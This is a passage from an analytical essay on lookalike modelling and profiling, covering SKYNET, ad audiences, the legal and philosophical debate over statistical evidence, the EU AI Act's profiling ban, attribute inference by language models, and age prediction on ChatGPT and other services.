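The analysts cautiously called this result "hopefully indicative" of good performance. They could have tested performance better by hiding couriers whom the NSA had identified in some other way, such as from a captured message. They could also have kept the mobile numbers from the reports that stayed in one place. The extra seeds would have included more people who were not couriers, but the travel filter could not have produced the result.

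### What a list gives away

A model's results can also leak information. At the time of Zang's audit, North Carolina had about 1.2 million Black and 4.0 million white active voters, so someone drawn at random from the two groups had a 23% chance of being Black. In 2021 the lookalike audience built from Black seeds included 139,000 people from a sample of a million Black voters and 17,000 from a sample of a million white voters. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 8, and being in the audience raises the chance that a voter is Black from 23% to 71%. Being in the Special Ad Audience, which did not use the sensitive features, raises it to 49%.

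The advertiser never sees the list of people in a lookalike audience, but if someone clicks on the ad and fills in a form on the advertiser's website, the advertiser gets their name and knows which audience the ad was for. A lookalike audience of diabetics would therefore give a company the names of people who probably have diabetes, or at least a higher chance of it, including some who never told anyone.

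Disclosure can hurt people even when the information is wrong. The SKYNET slides label the journalist Ahmad Zaidan a member of al-Qaeda, which he denies, and anyone can now read them.

The privacy of people on seed lists is also at risk. Anyone who can load two lists into Facebook's planning tool can use the subtraction method to estimate how many people are on both. If one list contained a single person, the estimate would reveal whether that person was on the other list. Meta makes this harder by requiring at least 100 people in a seed list and by giving estimates only as ranges.

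A more general test is to retrain the model with one seed left out and see how much the results change. Differential privacy, a mathematical standard for protecting records, turns this into a rule. For any possible result,

P(result with the person's record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

and the same holds with the two sides swapped. With ε = 0.1, no result can be more than about 10% likelier because one particular person was on the list. An outsider who sees the result therefore learns very little about whether that person was a seed.

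This protects the seeds but not the people the model ranks. If the model learned from thousands of other customers what diabetics buy, it would give a high score to someone who buys the same things, whether or not their record was in the training data. Protecting that person means restricting who may build or use such a list, as Meta began to do for health conditions in 2025.

Privacy protections can make attribute leakage harder to detect. Meta adds random noise to some measurements in its Variance Reduction System for privacy reasons, and Imana and colleagues point out that the noise makes it harder for the outside reviewer to check the figures.

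### When a proxy is legitimate

Every lookalike model uses proxies, because it can't observe the status itself. Whether a proxy is good evidence depends partly on how it is connected to the status.

Some proxies are causes. Heavy debts can push a person into fraud, but most people in debt never commit any, so a cause alone is usually weak evidence that the result followed. Other proxies are effects, such as the small test purchase a fraudster makes to see whether a stolen card works. An effect can be much stronger evidence, provided that few other things produce it. Travel between cities where militants operate is weaker evidence of courier work, because journalists who report on militants make the same trips.

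A proxy can also be related to the status only because both have the same cause. Older people are more likely to have a landline and more likely to need a hearing aid. A company selling hearing aids could use landlines to find customers, but they would help much less if it already knew people's ages. The relationship might also disappear if phone companies gave up landlines, even though people would still lose their hearing.

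Direct evidence gives a way to test any of these proxies. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from the north of a city and 1,000 from the south, and knows whether each applicant has a good payment history.

| | North: applicants | North: defaults | South: applicants | South: defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good payment history | 800 | 16 (2%) | 400 | 8 (2%) |
| Bad payment history | 200 | 40 (20%) | 600 | 120 (20%) |
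| All | 1,000 | 56 (5.6%) | 1,000 | 128 (12.8%) |

Applicants from the south default more than twice as often as those from the north, but among applicants with the same payment history, district makes no difference. A lender that used only district would estimate a 12.8% default risk for the 400 southerners with good histories, whose real risk is 2%.

The general form of the test is to calculate the proxy's likelihood ratio among people for whom the direct evidence, *E*, is the same:

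P(proxy | member, *E*) / P(proxy | non-member, *E*)

Among applicants with good payment histories, a third of those who default live in the south, and so do a third of those who repay. The ratio of these two shares is 1, so the lender should drop the district once it has the payment history.

A ratio other than 1 doesn't necessarily make the proxy legitimate, because the direct evidence may contain mistakes. Suppose the lender's records are wrong about one applicant in ten, in both districts. An applicant recorded as having a good history would then have a 2.5% risk of default in the north and 4.6% in the south. The district helps predict default again, but only because a good record in the south is more likely to be an error. Correcting the records would be better than using the district, since it would also stop the lender from penalising southerners who have paid on time.

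The district may also be predictive because it stands in for race. The lender can test this by checking whether the district is still predictive among people of the same race, but only if it knows their race. This is a serious objection to simply deleting race, because a company that doesn't record it can't find out whether its model is inferring it from other data. Brookings recommends "fairness through awareness", which means measuring a model's effects on each group and correcting them.

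American discrimination law contains something like the direct-evidence test. As Zang explains, someone challenging a practice must first show that it affects one group disproportionately. If the company answers that its business needs the practice, the challenger must then show that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same need. In Zang's example, an employer hiring for a job that involves lifting heavy supplies may test whether applicants can lift them, even if this means hiring more men. Gender is a proxy for that ability, and an employer who has watched an applicant lift the supplies has little reason to consider gender.

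All evidence works by proxy, so banning proxies altogether is unworkable. A fingerprint on a glass is a proxy for having held it, and a good payment history is a proxy for paying next year. Removing every feature that correlates with gender would leave a lookalike model with almost nothing to use. Directness is also relative. A payment history is more direct evidence of whether someone will pay than the district they live in, but less direct than knowing that they have just lost their job.

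But the reply doesn't justify a lender who has the payment history and uses the district anyway. The test compares two pieces of evidence, and one can make the other redundant even if both are imperfect. The reply also doesn't justify using a proxy that works only by sorting people by race, since a lender that may not use race directly has no better reason to use it indirectly.

The problem is harder when the proxy is the only evidence available. The NSA had metadata for 55 million phones and could not have found out what every owner did for a living. It could reasonably use travel patterns to decide which phones to examine first, if examining them would produce better evidence and do little harm.

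## From group statistics to a judgement about one person

When a phone travels like a courier's, an analyst can look at it more closely without judging its owner. Sooner or later somebody does judge the owner, and may conclude that he is a courier or that he carried a particular message. A lookalike score is much better evidence of what someone is than of any particular thing he did.

### Status and act

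Suppose again that 1,000 of Pakistan's 55 million phones belong to couriers, and that one of these couriers took a certain letter from Peshawar to Lahore. If we pick a phone at random, the chance that its owner took the letter is 1 in 55 million. If we then learn for certain that he is a courier, the chance rises to 1 in 1,000, which is 55,000 times higher but still only 0.1%.

A shop looking for likely buyers only needs to judge a person's status, but a criminal court usually also has to decide what the person did. In *Robinson v. California* (1962), the US Supreme Court struck down a state law that made it a crime to be addicted to narcotics, because it punished people for a condition and not for anything they had done.

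War is different because the law of armed conflict generally lets an army attack enemy fighters for being fighters, even while they sleep. An officer using a system like Lavender, which scores residents of Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group, would therefore need to establish that a person is a member rather than that they committed a particular act.

### A profile as evidence of one crime

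Di Bello and colleagues use the gap between status and act to argue that a profile is no evidence of guilt at all. By a profile they mean stable characteristics, such as age, ancestry or a criminal record, that are more common among people who commit a type of crime. Their argument has three premises:

1. The prosecution has to prove a specific hypothesis, which normally includes when, where and how the defendant committed the crime.
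2. Evidence is probative (it counts towards guilt) only if it makes that specific hypothesis more likely.
3. A profile doesn't make the specific hypothesis more likely, or hardly does.

If all three are true, a profile is not probative of guilt. Few people would dispute the first premise for murder, theft or drug trafficking. Di Bello and colleagues concede the second to their opponents, who defend profiles by appealing to probability. The argument therefore depends on the third.

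In their burglary example, a previous conviction has a likelihood ratio of about 80, but that is an average over burglaries of every kind. To show how much such an average can hide, they imagine an area where 1% of people have previous convictions and four kinds of burglary are equally common:

| Kind of burglary | Share committed by people with convictions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Wealthy area, daytime | 40% | 40 |
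| Wealthy area, night | 70% | 70 |
| Poor area, daytime | 90% | 90 |
| Poor area, night | 95% | 95 |
| All four together | 74% | 74 |

Di Bello and colleagues conclude that the ratio is effectively undefined if we don't know the kind of burglary. Their own figures suggest otherwise, because the ratio is at least 40 in every row. A detective who knows nothing about the burglary therefore still knows that a conviction is strong evidence. A conviction would be worthless as evidence only if people with convictions committed just 1% of the burglaries of that kind. The example shows that the ratio is uncertain, which is much weaker than the third premise.

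The premise is more convincing in the case of the Vue brothers. In 1992 someone sent a package of raw opium to the Minneapolis apartment they rented, and an expert witness told the jury that 95% of the area's opium smuggling cases involved Hmong people. The ratio of about 15 comes from this figure. Di Bello and O'Neil's *Profile Evidence, Fairness, and the Risks of Mistaken Convictions* calculates from the same data that a Hmong resident was 297 times as likely to be trafficking as a resident who was not Hmong. If there were two otherwise equally likely suspects and only one was Hmong, this would put the chance that he was the guilty one at 99.7%.

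Neither figure accounts for what the police already knew. If Hmong smugglers sometimes used the addresses of neighbours who knew nothing about it, most innocent people who received such packages would also be Hmong. If, for example, 90% of them were, Hmong ancestry would have a ratio of 95% / 90%, or about 1.06, among people who had received a package, and would add almost no evidence of guilt. The 95% also counts only the cases the police knew about. The jury convicted the brothers, but an appeal court reversed the convictions because the prosecution had invited jurors to weigh the brothers' ancestry in deciding guilt.

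None of this rules out screening people for a status. Di Bello and colleagues expect less resistance to profiles in pretrial release decisions, because the judge wants to know whether the defendant is likely to commit any offence, not a particular one. The same holds for a bank deciding which new accounts to watch. But if a shop in the town loses $5,000 to a fraudster and the bank names its highest-scoring customer as the culprit, the bank is accusing that customer of a specific act, not just assigning them a status.

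### The case for using group statistics at trial

Koehler and Shaviro (1990) argue in *Veridical Verdicts* that openly statistical evidence is no less probative than other kinds, and that courts which refuse it should expect to reach more wrong verdicts. They leave open whether other values, such as fairness, justify accepting those extra errors.

Redmayne's *The Relevance of Bad Character* (2002) applies the same reasoning to previous convictions. It uses data from England and Wales to compare people released from custody with the general population over two years. Whatever their earlier offence, those released were 46 times as likely to commit a burglary, 30 times as likely to commit a robbery and 14 times as likely to commit a violent offence. Redmayne concludes that a criminal record is usually probative enough for a court to hear.

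These ratios probably overstate what a record adds at trial. If detectives began with a list of known burglars, every suspect on it has a record, so having one can't help them choose between suspects. But juries seem to give records much less weight than these ratios would. Redmayne cites trial simulations in which hearing about a previous conviction raised magistrates' average estimate of the probability of guilt from 40% to 60%, and jurors' from 50% to 66%. In both cases the estimated odds of guilt roughly doubled.

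In an earlier paper, Di Bello and O'Neil accepted that profiles can be probative of guilt, which Di Bello now denies. They objected that using profiles is unfair, because an innocent defendant who fits one runs a higher risk of conviction than one who faces a similar charge and doesn't fit it. A mistaken eyewitness can name anybody, whereas a profile can only count against the people who match it. This objection applies even if the statistics are perfect. A reporter who covers militants would have the same suspicious travel history in every investigation, however many times he had been cleared.

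Picinali (2015), in *Base-rates of Negative Traits*, disagrees. He argues that there is no decisive moral reason to ignore accurate statistics about a group, even a disadvantaged one, when judging one of its members. He distinguishes letting a court hear a statistic from convicting on that statistic alone. He thinks the second has little practical relevance because such a case would hardly ever come to trial. Outside the courts, judging someone on a statistic alone is not unusual, since an agency that ranks a whole population may have no information about a person except the score.

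### The prisoners and the gatecrasher

The literature on the proof paradox is about whether a statistic can ever be enough. Bolinger's *Explaining the Justificatory Asymmetry between Statistical & Individualized Evidence* illustrates the paradox with two cases. In the first, 95 of the 100 prisoners in a yard assault a guard while the other five stand against the wall. The security footage is too grainy to identify anyone. Prosecutors charge one of the hundred, Alex, who is 95% likely to be guilty. In the second, a single prisoner attacks the guard, and a witness who is right 85% of the time in such conditions names Alex. Most people would convict Alex only in the second case, although he is more likely to be guilty in the first.

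The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen had published a similar example about civil law in 1977. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 paid and the rest climbed over the fence. The organisers issued no tickets, so nobody can tell who paid. Civil courts generally require only that a claim be more likely true than false, and each spectator is 50.1% likely to be a gatecrasher. The organisers could apparently sue all thousand spectators and win every case, including those against the 499 who had paid.

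Real courts have faced similar claims. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a driver said that a bus had forced her off the road. She couldn't identify the bus, but she sued the company licensed to run buses on that street. The highest court in Massachusetts held that the mathematical chance that the bus was the company's was not enough.

The argument about specific crimes can't explain these cases. Being in the yard during the assault is tied to a time and place and greatly raises the chance that Alex took part in this particular assault. Di Bello and colleagues accept that the prisoners and the gatecrasher are not examples of profiling.

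Suppose 95% of the accounts that a bank's lookalike model flags are fraudulent. The model flags a customer's account, and the bank has to decide whether to close it and report her to the police.

### Whether the model would have flagged her anyway

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher (2012) use the idea of sensitivity to explain the paradox. A belief is sensitive if we would not have held it had it been false. If Alex had stayed by the wall, the witness would probably not have named him. But the numbers would have been almost the same, with 94 attackers instead of 95, so we would still have thought him guilty.

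For the bank, this means asking whether the model would have flagged the customer had she been honest. If it relied on her age, her district and how long she had lived there, it probably would have flagged her anyway, because those facts would have been the same. It probably would not have flagged her if it relied on a small test purchase followed by an attempt to empty the card. In either case, the model could be right 95% of the time.

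The answer can also differ between two people with the same score. Suppose one courier travels only to carry messages, while another is also a lorry driver who would have made the same trips anyway. A flag is correct for both men but sensitive only for the first. To tell them apart, the analysts would need to know why each man travels, which none of SKYNET's 80 features recorded.

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher are more concerned about incentives than about sensitivity, which they do not think courts should care about for its own sake. A prisoner who expects a conviction whether or not he joins the assault has less reason to stay out of it. Likewise, a customer whose score depends on her district can't lower it by being honest.

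Di Bello and O'Neil find this explanation incomplete. Statistics remove the incentive only if they are nearly enough for a conviction on their own, and they seldom are. Weaker deterrence also harms the public in general, so it doesn't explain why an innocent defendant has a special reason to complain. But a score that triggers an automatic penalty is enough on its own, so the worry about incentives applies better to a bank's model than to most trials.

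### Mistakes that call for an explanation

Martin Smith (2018) proposes a different standard, called normic support. Evidence gives a conclusion normic support if we would need an explanation for the conclusion turning out false despite that evidence. Suppose you have a lottery ticket with a one in a million chance of winning. You can be almost sure that it lost, but a win would need no explanation, because some ticket had to win. But if the newspaper printed a different number and your ticket had still won, there would have to be an explanation, such as a misprint.

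The bank's score gives no normic support. Five in every hundred flagged customers are honest, and if she is one of them, nothing unusual has happened. A recording that appears to show her using a stolen card would give normic support, because if she were innocent, something would have to explain the recording, such as a lookalike in the ordinary sense or a doctored video.

This account fits the intuition about the prisoners well, but it gives odd results when error rates differ. A newspaper that misprinted the winning number once in every hundred draws would still give normic support, although it would be wrong far more often than someone who assumed that the ticket had lost. The account also has trouble with DNA evidence. If one person in a billion has a certain DNA profile, an innocent person's match could be a coincidence that needs no further explanation, yet courts have convicted people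 on little evidence besides a DNA match.

Di Bello and colleagues think normic support depends on their idea of specificity. We look for an explanation of the recording because we assumed a particular event produced it, but nobody assumed that any event linked the customer's district to a fraud.

### Knowing that someone is probably guilty

Sarah Moss argues in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018) that a verdict requires knowledge, and that people can know that something is probable. For example, someone who has seen the forecast can know that it will probably rain. On this view, a civil court must know that the defendant is probably liable, and showing that the chance is above 50% isn't enough.

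Moss holds that when we form beliefs about people, we should often keep in mind that they may be exceptions to the statistics. In the gatecrasher case, this spectator may have paid, and the organisers have no evidence that addresses that possibility. So although they know that 501 of the spectators are gatecrashers, they do not know that this one probably is.

By the same reasoning, the bank knows that 95% of flagged accounts are fraudulent but does not yet know that the customer is probably a fraudster. A higher score from the same model wouldn't change that unless it ruled out some innocent explanation. Calling her might, because if she can't answer basic questions about herself, the bank has evidence that she isn't one of the exceptions.

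It is hard to say why the bank must consider that she might be an exception, while a court need not consider in the same way that an eyewitness might be one of the 15% who are wrong. Di Bello and colleagues point out that no evidence rules out an alternative completely. Moss answers, partly on moral grounds, that people are owed this consideration. A critic could reply that Alex is owed it just as much when a witness names him.

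### When the stakes raise the standard

Other philosophers defend moral encroachment, the view that how much evidence we need before we may believe something depends partly on how bad it would be, morally, to be wrong. Rima Basu goes further and argues that a belief can itself wrong the person it is about. In her central example, which Ross describes in *Profiling, Neutrality and Social Equality*, someone concludes from reliable studies that a Black diner will tip less. Basu thinks the diner has a complaint even if the studies are right.

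Bolinger explains the moral costs through the idea of settling a question. Settling that Alex is guilty means no longer looking for evidence or allowing for the possibility that he is innocent. Bolinger argues that this is reasonable only if new evidence is unlikely to change our confidence much and the remaining doubt makes no difference to what we should do.

Group statistics do badly on the first condition because one new fact can overturn a conclusion based on them. If we learn that Alex is a pacifist, and that only 5% of pacifists ever take part in assaults, we can no longer rely on the 95%. Koehler and Shaviro accept that people dislike acting on estimates that could easily change, but deny that refusing to act on them makes verdicts more accurate.

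The second condition depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose wrongly closing an honest account is ten times as bad as leaving a fraudulent one open. Closing an account is then worthwhile if the chance of fraud is above 10/11, or about 91%, so a score of 95% is high enough. If wrongly closing an account is 30 times as bad, the chance must be above 30/31, or about 97%, and the same score is too low.

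Bolinger argues that statistics about stable groups make errors more serious because the same people bear the risk repeatedly. This applies to a model that has inferred customers' ethnicity from their purchases, but not to a list of everyone who used a cash machine on the night criminals tampered with it, because that group will probably never come up again. People's own actions can also make an error less serious. Someone who freely makes a false confession has much less reason to complain about a wrongful conviction than someone picked out by their address.

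This explanation is easy to apply because it identifies what the bank can change. A text message asking the customer to confirm a payment does her little harm, so a much lower score can justify it. Ross objects that the explanation gives the wrong result when a belief leads to no action. For example, a security guard who hates his employer may conclude from a shopper's race that she is a thief, but do nothing about it. Many people would still object, even though his belief puts her at no risk.

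### Whether all evidence is about groups

Frederick Schauer denies any deep difference between statistical evidence and individualised evidence, meaning evidence tied to what a particular person did. He argues that even an apparently individual assessment is "simply an aggregate of stereotypes". An officer who suspects a driver is drunk because the car is weaving between lanes relies on a generalisation about drivers who weave. Similarly, we trust a witness because witnesses usually recognise people correctly.

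Schauer is right that generalising can't be what makes evidence objectionable, but it doesn't follow that all generalisations are equally useful for every purpose. Di Bello and colleagues compare two ways of using the fact that a defendant is a young man. If a witness saw a young man running from the scene, the fact connects the defendant to this crime. If the only evidence is that young men commit more crimes of this type, it connects him to a category of crime. Both inferences rely on a generalisation and on a fact that is true of millions of people.

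Liu and Liang (2020), in *What it means to respect individuality*, suggest instead that evidence is individualised if we can reasonably believe that whatever makes the statistical connection hold is true of this person. In their example, 90% of the Buddhists in some population have a disease, but a medical test that is 90% reliable indicates that John, a Buddhist, doesn't have it. Liu and Liang think the test should take priority because it works through a process in John's own body, while the high rate of disease is only a fact about the group.

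Their conclusion doesn't follow from the numbers. Out of 1,000 such Buddhists, 900 are ill, and the test wrongly clears 90 of them. It also correctly clears 90 of the 100 who are healthy. John is therefore as likely to be ill as healthy, and a doctor who ignored the group would be too confident in sending him home. Their distinction is more useful for deciding which features deserve suspicion. A test purchase leads to a high fraud score because of how criminals use stolen cards, and we can check whether that explains this customer's purchase. When a high score comes from an embedding, it may be impossible to say what connects the customer to fraud.

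Recent defenders of algorithmic decisions in law emphasise accuracy. A judge who decides on bail by looking at someone's job, record and manner in court relies on generalisations that perhaps nobody has tested, whereas a model's generalisations can at least be compared with what happened. The defenders say that reducing mistakes is always a reason to use a tool, though other values may outweigh it. They also point out that treating like cases alike requires a court to compare people. In the prison yard, convicting everybody would produce 95 correct verdicts and five wrong ones, while acquitting everybody would produce 95 wrong ones.

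This is a good defence of a properly tested tool, but a much weaker one of the security systems described earlier. The NSA tested SKYNET on a handful of couriers, and the Israeli Security Agency's model learned from its agents' opinions about which alerts were relevant. A good average also doesn't show who bears the mistakes. A list can be accurate overall while most of the innocent people on it are reporters and lorry drivers.

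### Suspending judgement

Ross tries to avoid both moralising about beliefs and ignoring good statistics. He argues that we can decline to form a belief for moral reasons, even when the evidence would justify it. In one example, an interviewer vaguely remembers that a job candidate may once have had an affair with a friend of hers. She could check an old email, but knows the answer would make her hostile, so she stops thinking about it until the interview is over, without believing anything against the evidence.

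Ross recommends this as a standing policy when the only evidence about someone's honesty, virtue or intelligence is their demographic group. One reason is the risk of repeated suspicion. Another is social equality, which he thinks requires us to start without a view of whether one person deserves more esteem than another. The policy therefore covers favourable assumptions too, such as that an Asian person must be good at maths. It doesn't cover illness, so a doctor may still use ancestry when checking for sickle cell disease.

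Ross doesn't reject all statistics about people. If 19 of the 20 crew on a ship's deck torture a passenger, and one of the 20 later moves in next door, he thinks it reasonable not to give that neighbour a spare key. People who were on the ship aren't a group that faces suspicion everywhere. A fraud score built from recent payments is closer to the ship case, while one built from age, district and surname is closer to the profiles Ross rejects.

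The policy is harder for an institution to follow than for a neighbour. A bank has a second or two to allow or block a payment, and either choice affects the customer. Ross accepts that urgency can be a reason not to suspend judgement, though he finds it hard to think of exceptions for profiles about virtue. The bank could mostly follow him by leaving demographic features out of the score, holding the payment and asking the customer about it. But a model can still reconstruct the omitted features.

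### Particularised suspicion in the United States

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches and seizures, and requires warrants to be based on probable cause and to specify whom or what the police will search or seize. Officers need only reasonable suspicion for a brief stop. Liu and Liang quote *United States v. Montero-Camargo* (2000), in which a federal appeals court ruled that reasonable suspicion must be "particularized suspicion" and cannot be based on ethnicity or nationality. Border agents had stopped two cars that turned around before a checkpoint. The court held that the drivers' Hispanic appearance should not count, because most people in the area shared it, but it upheld the stop because of other facts.

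A pattern of behaviour can be enough to justify a stop. In *United States v. Sokolow* (1989), agents stopped a man at Honolulu airport after he had paid $2,100 in cash for two tickets, flown to Miami for only 48 hours and checked no luggage. Each fact was innocent by itself, but the Supreme Court found that together they justified the stop. The facts also matched a profile of drug couriers, but this made no difference. The officer had to be able to list the facts, which is possible with a simple classifier but not with an embedding alone.

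The Court has also ruled on a case similar to the prison yard. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), police found cocaine in a car with three men in it, and none of them would say whose it was. The Court ruled that the police could arrest all three, because people in a small car are often acting together. In *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), it had ruled that police could not search every customer in a bar, because being near a suspect is not by itself a reason for suspicion. Arrests and searches require much less proof than convictions, so neither ruling resolves the paradox.

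Phone location data raises the problem again. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026) describes *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about the 2019 robbery of a Virginia credit union. The police used a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify phones that were near a place at a certain time. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that obtaining this data is a search, according to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search*. The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was specific enough and had probable cause.

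Unlike a lookalike list, a geofence starts from one crime, at one time and place. It meets Di Bello and colleagues' demand for specificity but still includes everyone who, like the innocent prisoners in the yard, happened to be nearby. A model like SKYNET's has the opposite weakness, because it selects people whose behaviour is unusual without connecting them to any crime.

### The EU's ban on predicting crime from profiles

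The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, sets a similar limit for machines. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that assess or predict the risk of a person committing a criminal offence "based solely on the profiling" of that person or on their personality traits. Its preamble lists nationality, number of children, level of debt and type of car among the characteristics that are not enough for suspicion. Torch Concepts had bought data on several such characteristics for its search for dangerous visitors to military bases.

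The Act has an exception for systems that support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. Police who have a witness and a suspect may therefore use a model to help them assess the case. They may not follow the usual order in lookalike modelling, which is to rank the whole population by its likeness to past offenders and begin with the names at the top, if the ranking rests only on profiles.

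The ban has wide gaps, however. The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for national security, defence or military purposes, so a European agency could still build something like SKYNET. The ban covers only criminal offences, so it probably doesn't apply to a welfare office looking for rule breaches that aren't crimes. The word "solely" is the hardest part to apply. A police force could add one fact about a person's own conduct, such as a reported threat, to a score otherwise based on age, debts and address, and the Act sets no minimum for how much that fact must contribute.

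## Models that infer hidden attributes of people

The EU's ban on predicting crime concerns characteristics such as nationality and debts, which an agency can often look up. If nobody has recorded a characteristic, a model may be able to infer it from behaviour, which researchers call attribute inference. It works much like lookalike modelling, but starts with people whose characteristic is known instead of a seed list. ChatGPT, Instagram and YouTube now use it to guess which users are minors.

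### From Facebook likes to written comments

Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel published the best-known early demonstration of such a model in 2013. More than 58,000 volunteers shared their Facebook likes and answered questionnaires about themselves. The researchers compressed each person's likes into a short list of numbers and trained a regression model on them. The model distinguished Black from white Americans in 95% of cases, gay from straight men in 88%, and Democrats from Republicans in 85%. The likes rarely revealed these attributes directly. For example, fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked openly gay pages.

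These percentages are AUCs, which measure how well the model tells apart two people, one from each group. Finding gay men in a crowd is much harder. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, a threshold that flags 5% of straight men would flag about half of the gay men. If 5% of the men in the crowd are gay, only about 35% of those flagged would be gay. In a country that punishes homosexuality, a list of the flagged men would endanger everyone on it, including the straight men.

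In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer people's traits from their writing without any training on the task. They tested the models on comments by 520 Reddit users. The best model's first guess about traits such as age, location and income was right about 85% of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right about 95% of the time. In one example, a commuter's complaint about waiting for a "hook turn" is a clue that they are in Melbourne, where drivers make this manoeuvre.

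Later researchers have reused the test. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) adapts the test's instructions, which tell the model to play a guessing game, reason step by step and give its three best guesses.

Staab's accuracy figures, including the 85%, measure how often the model agreed with confident human readers. The researchers took the correct answers from people who had read the same comments as the model, and kept only the traits those readers were fairly sure about. The model's accuracy would be lower for a random Reddit user, who may have revealed very little.

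*InferPriv* (2026) tests a newer risk, that an AI assistant's messages reveal private facts about its user. A second model is given one outgoing message and makes up to three guesses at a private fact about the user, without a list of possible answers or access to what the assistant remembers about them. Practical requests don't count as private facts, so if the assistant requests transport, the model has to guess why the user needs it. This is harder than guessing a named trait from a collection of comments, and closer to what a curious recipient could do.

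### How companies estimate age

Age prediction is the most widespread use of attribute inference on individuals. Fortune (2026) distinguishes it from age verification, because a model can estimate someone's age but can't confirm a date of birth.

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction to ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026 (*Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). The table draws on that post, OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, Meta's *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences* (2026), an announcement by YouTube, and Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*.

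| Service | Signals the company lists | What happens to a suspected minor | How an adult can correct a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Topics discussed, times of use, usage patterns, age of the account, stated age | Teen mode, with limits on sexual and violent content | Live selfie or government ID |
| Instagram and Facebook | Posts about birthdays or school grades, visual clues in photos and videos | Teen Account, or deactivation if the person seems to be under 13 | Proof of age, such as an ID |
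| YouTube | Searches, kinds of videos watched, age of the account | No personalised ads or age-restricted videos | Credit card or government ID |
| Claude | Unspecified "indicators of minor activity" | Anthropic disables the account | Selfie, ID or a digital ID app |

None of these documents gives an error rate. OpenAI acknowledges that its prediction "is not perfect", and YouTube says its method is "working well" in other countries. eWeek's *Meta Launches AI Age Checks for Teens Without Accuracy Data* (2026) criticised Meta for the same omission.

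The signals vary in strength. A post that reads "I'm 13 today" is strong evidence of age, because few adults would write it. Watching videos about a computer game is weak evidence, because many adults watch them too. Meta also uses visual clues, and clarified in July 2026 that its AI looks for general visual patterns suggesting that someone underage is in a photo, without identifying people or using biometric data. Most parents' holiday photos also show someone underage, so to be useful the signal has to distinguish children's accounts from those of parents and teachers, just as SKYNET's travel data had to distinguish couriers from reporters.

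### How many flagged users are minors

Suppose 5% of a service's million users are minors, and its model for detecting them has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate. The model flags 45,000 of the 50,000 minors and 47,500 of the 950,000 adults, so only about 49% of flagged users are minors. A flag is strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 18, but adults outnumber minors 19 to 1.

The relevant base rate is the share of minors among accounts registered to adults, because teenagers who give their real age go into ChatGPT's teen mode anyway. About 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report from early 2026. ChatGPT now has over a billion weekly users. If half of the minors gave their true age, about 50 million of the other 950 million users, or 5%, would be minors.

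The same report found that OpenAI's system at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, a recall of 88%. The report gave no false positive rate, so this table shows what three possible rates would mean for the 950 million.

| False positive rate | Minors flagged | Adults flagged | Share of flagged users who are minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 44 million | 9 million | 83% |
| 5% | 44 million | 45 million | 49% |
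| 15% | 44 million | 135 million | 25% |

At the same recall, the system could be right or wrong about most of the people it flags. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that more than a few adult subscribers had been put in teen mode, which shows that false positives happen but not how often.

Even a published error rate might not show which adults are most often mistaken for minors. Behaviour doesn't change abruptly at 18, so young adults will look the most like minors. If people aged 18 and 19 make up a tenth of adults, and the model misclassifies 40% of them but only about 1% of older adults, the average error rate is about 5%.

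OpenAI defaults to its safer teen mode when it is unsure of someone's age. This makes sense if missing a minor is much worse than restricting an adult. If missing a minor is ten times as bad, teen mode is the better choice whenever the chance that someone is a minor is above 1/11, or about 9%. At that threshold, most people near the cutoff would be adults. But losing an account is a much greater harm than losing access to violent role play, so Anthropic should require a higher probability before it disables an account.

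### The minors a model misses

The 12% may not apply to teenagers who claim to be adults, the group that matters most. It is unclear which minors OpenAI tested. If most of them had given their real age, they may not have been typical of this group, because a 16-year-old who lies to get around the restrictions may also avoid mentioning school.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, describes a test in which the institute's staff registered accounts as adults and used them over many days. OpenAI never moved any of these accounts to teen mode, even after testers told the chatbot they were 13 and it acknowledged this.

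Adults pretending to be teenagers on new accounts may not use ChatGPT as real teenagers do, so the test doesn't measure recall. The test is still troubling, because a user's statement that they are 13 is much stronger evidence than the time of day they log in. OpenAI had said in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) that people who state an age between 13 and 17 go into the teen version automatically, but that promise may cover only the age given at registration.

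Australia has the best evidence on what happens in practice. Since 10 December 2025, its law has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent children under 16 from having accounts. *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a report by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, says that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December. But one child can have several accounts, some of them unused, so this number is a poor measure of recall.

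The regulator also surveyed 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15. The share whose child had at least one account fell from 49.7% to 31.3%. Among parents whose child had been on Instagram, 69% said the child still had an account there. The figures were almost the same for TikTok and Snapchat, and 49% for YouTube. Two thirds of the parents whose children had kept an account said the platform had not yet asked the child to verify their age.

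According to these answers, Instagram had removed at most about three in ten of these children's accounts within two months, since the children or their parents closed some of the lost accounts. Parents may not know about every account, and platforms may have been introducing checks gradually, but this is still far below a recall of 88%. Although the two figures concern different companies and age limits, they show why a developer's own test can't replace counting the minors who remain.

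### What appeals can correct

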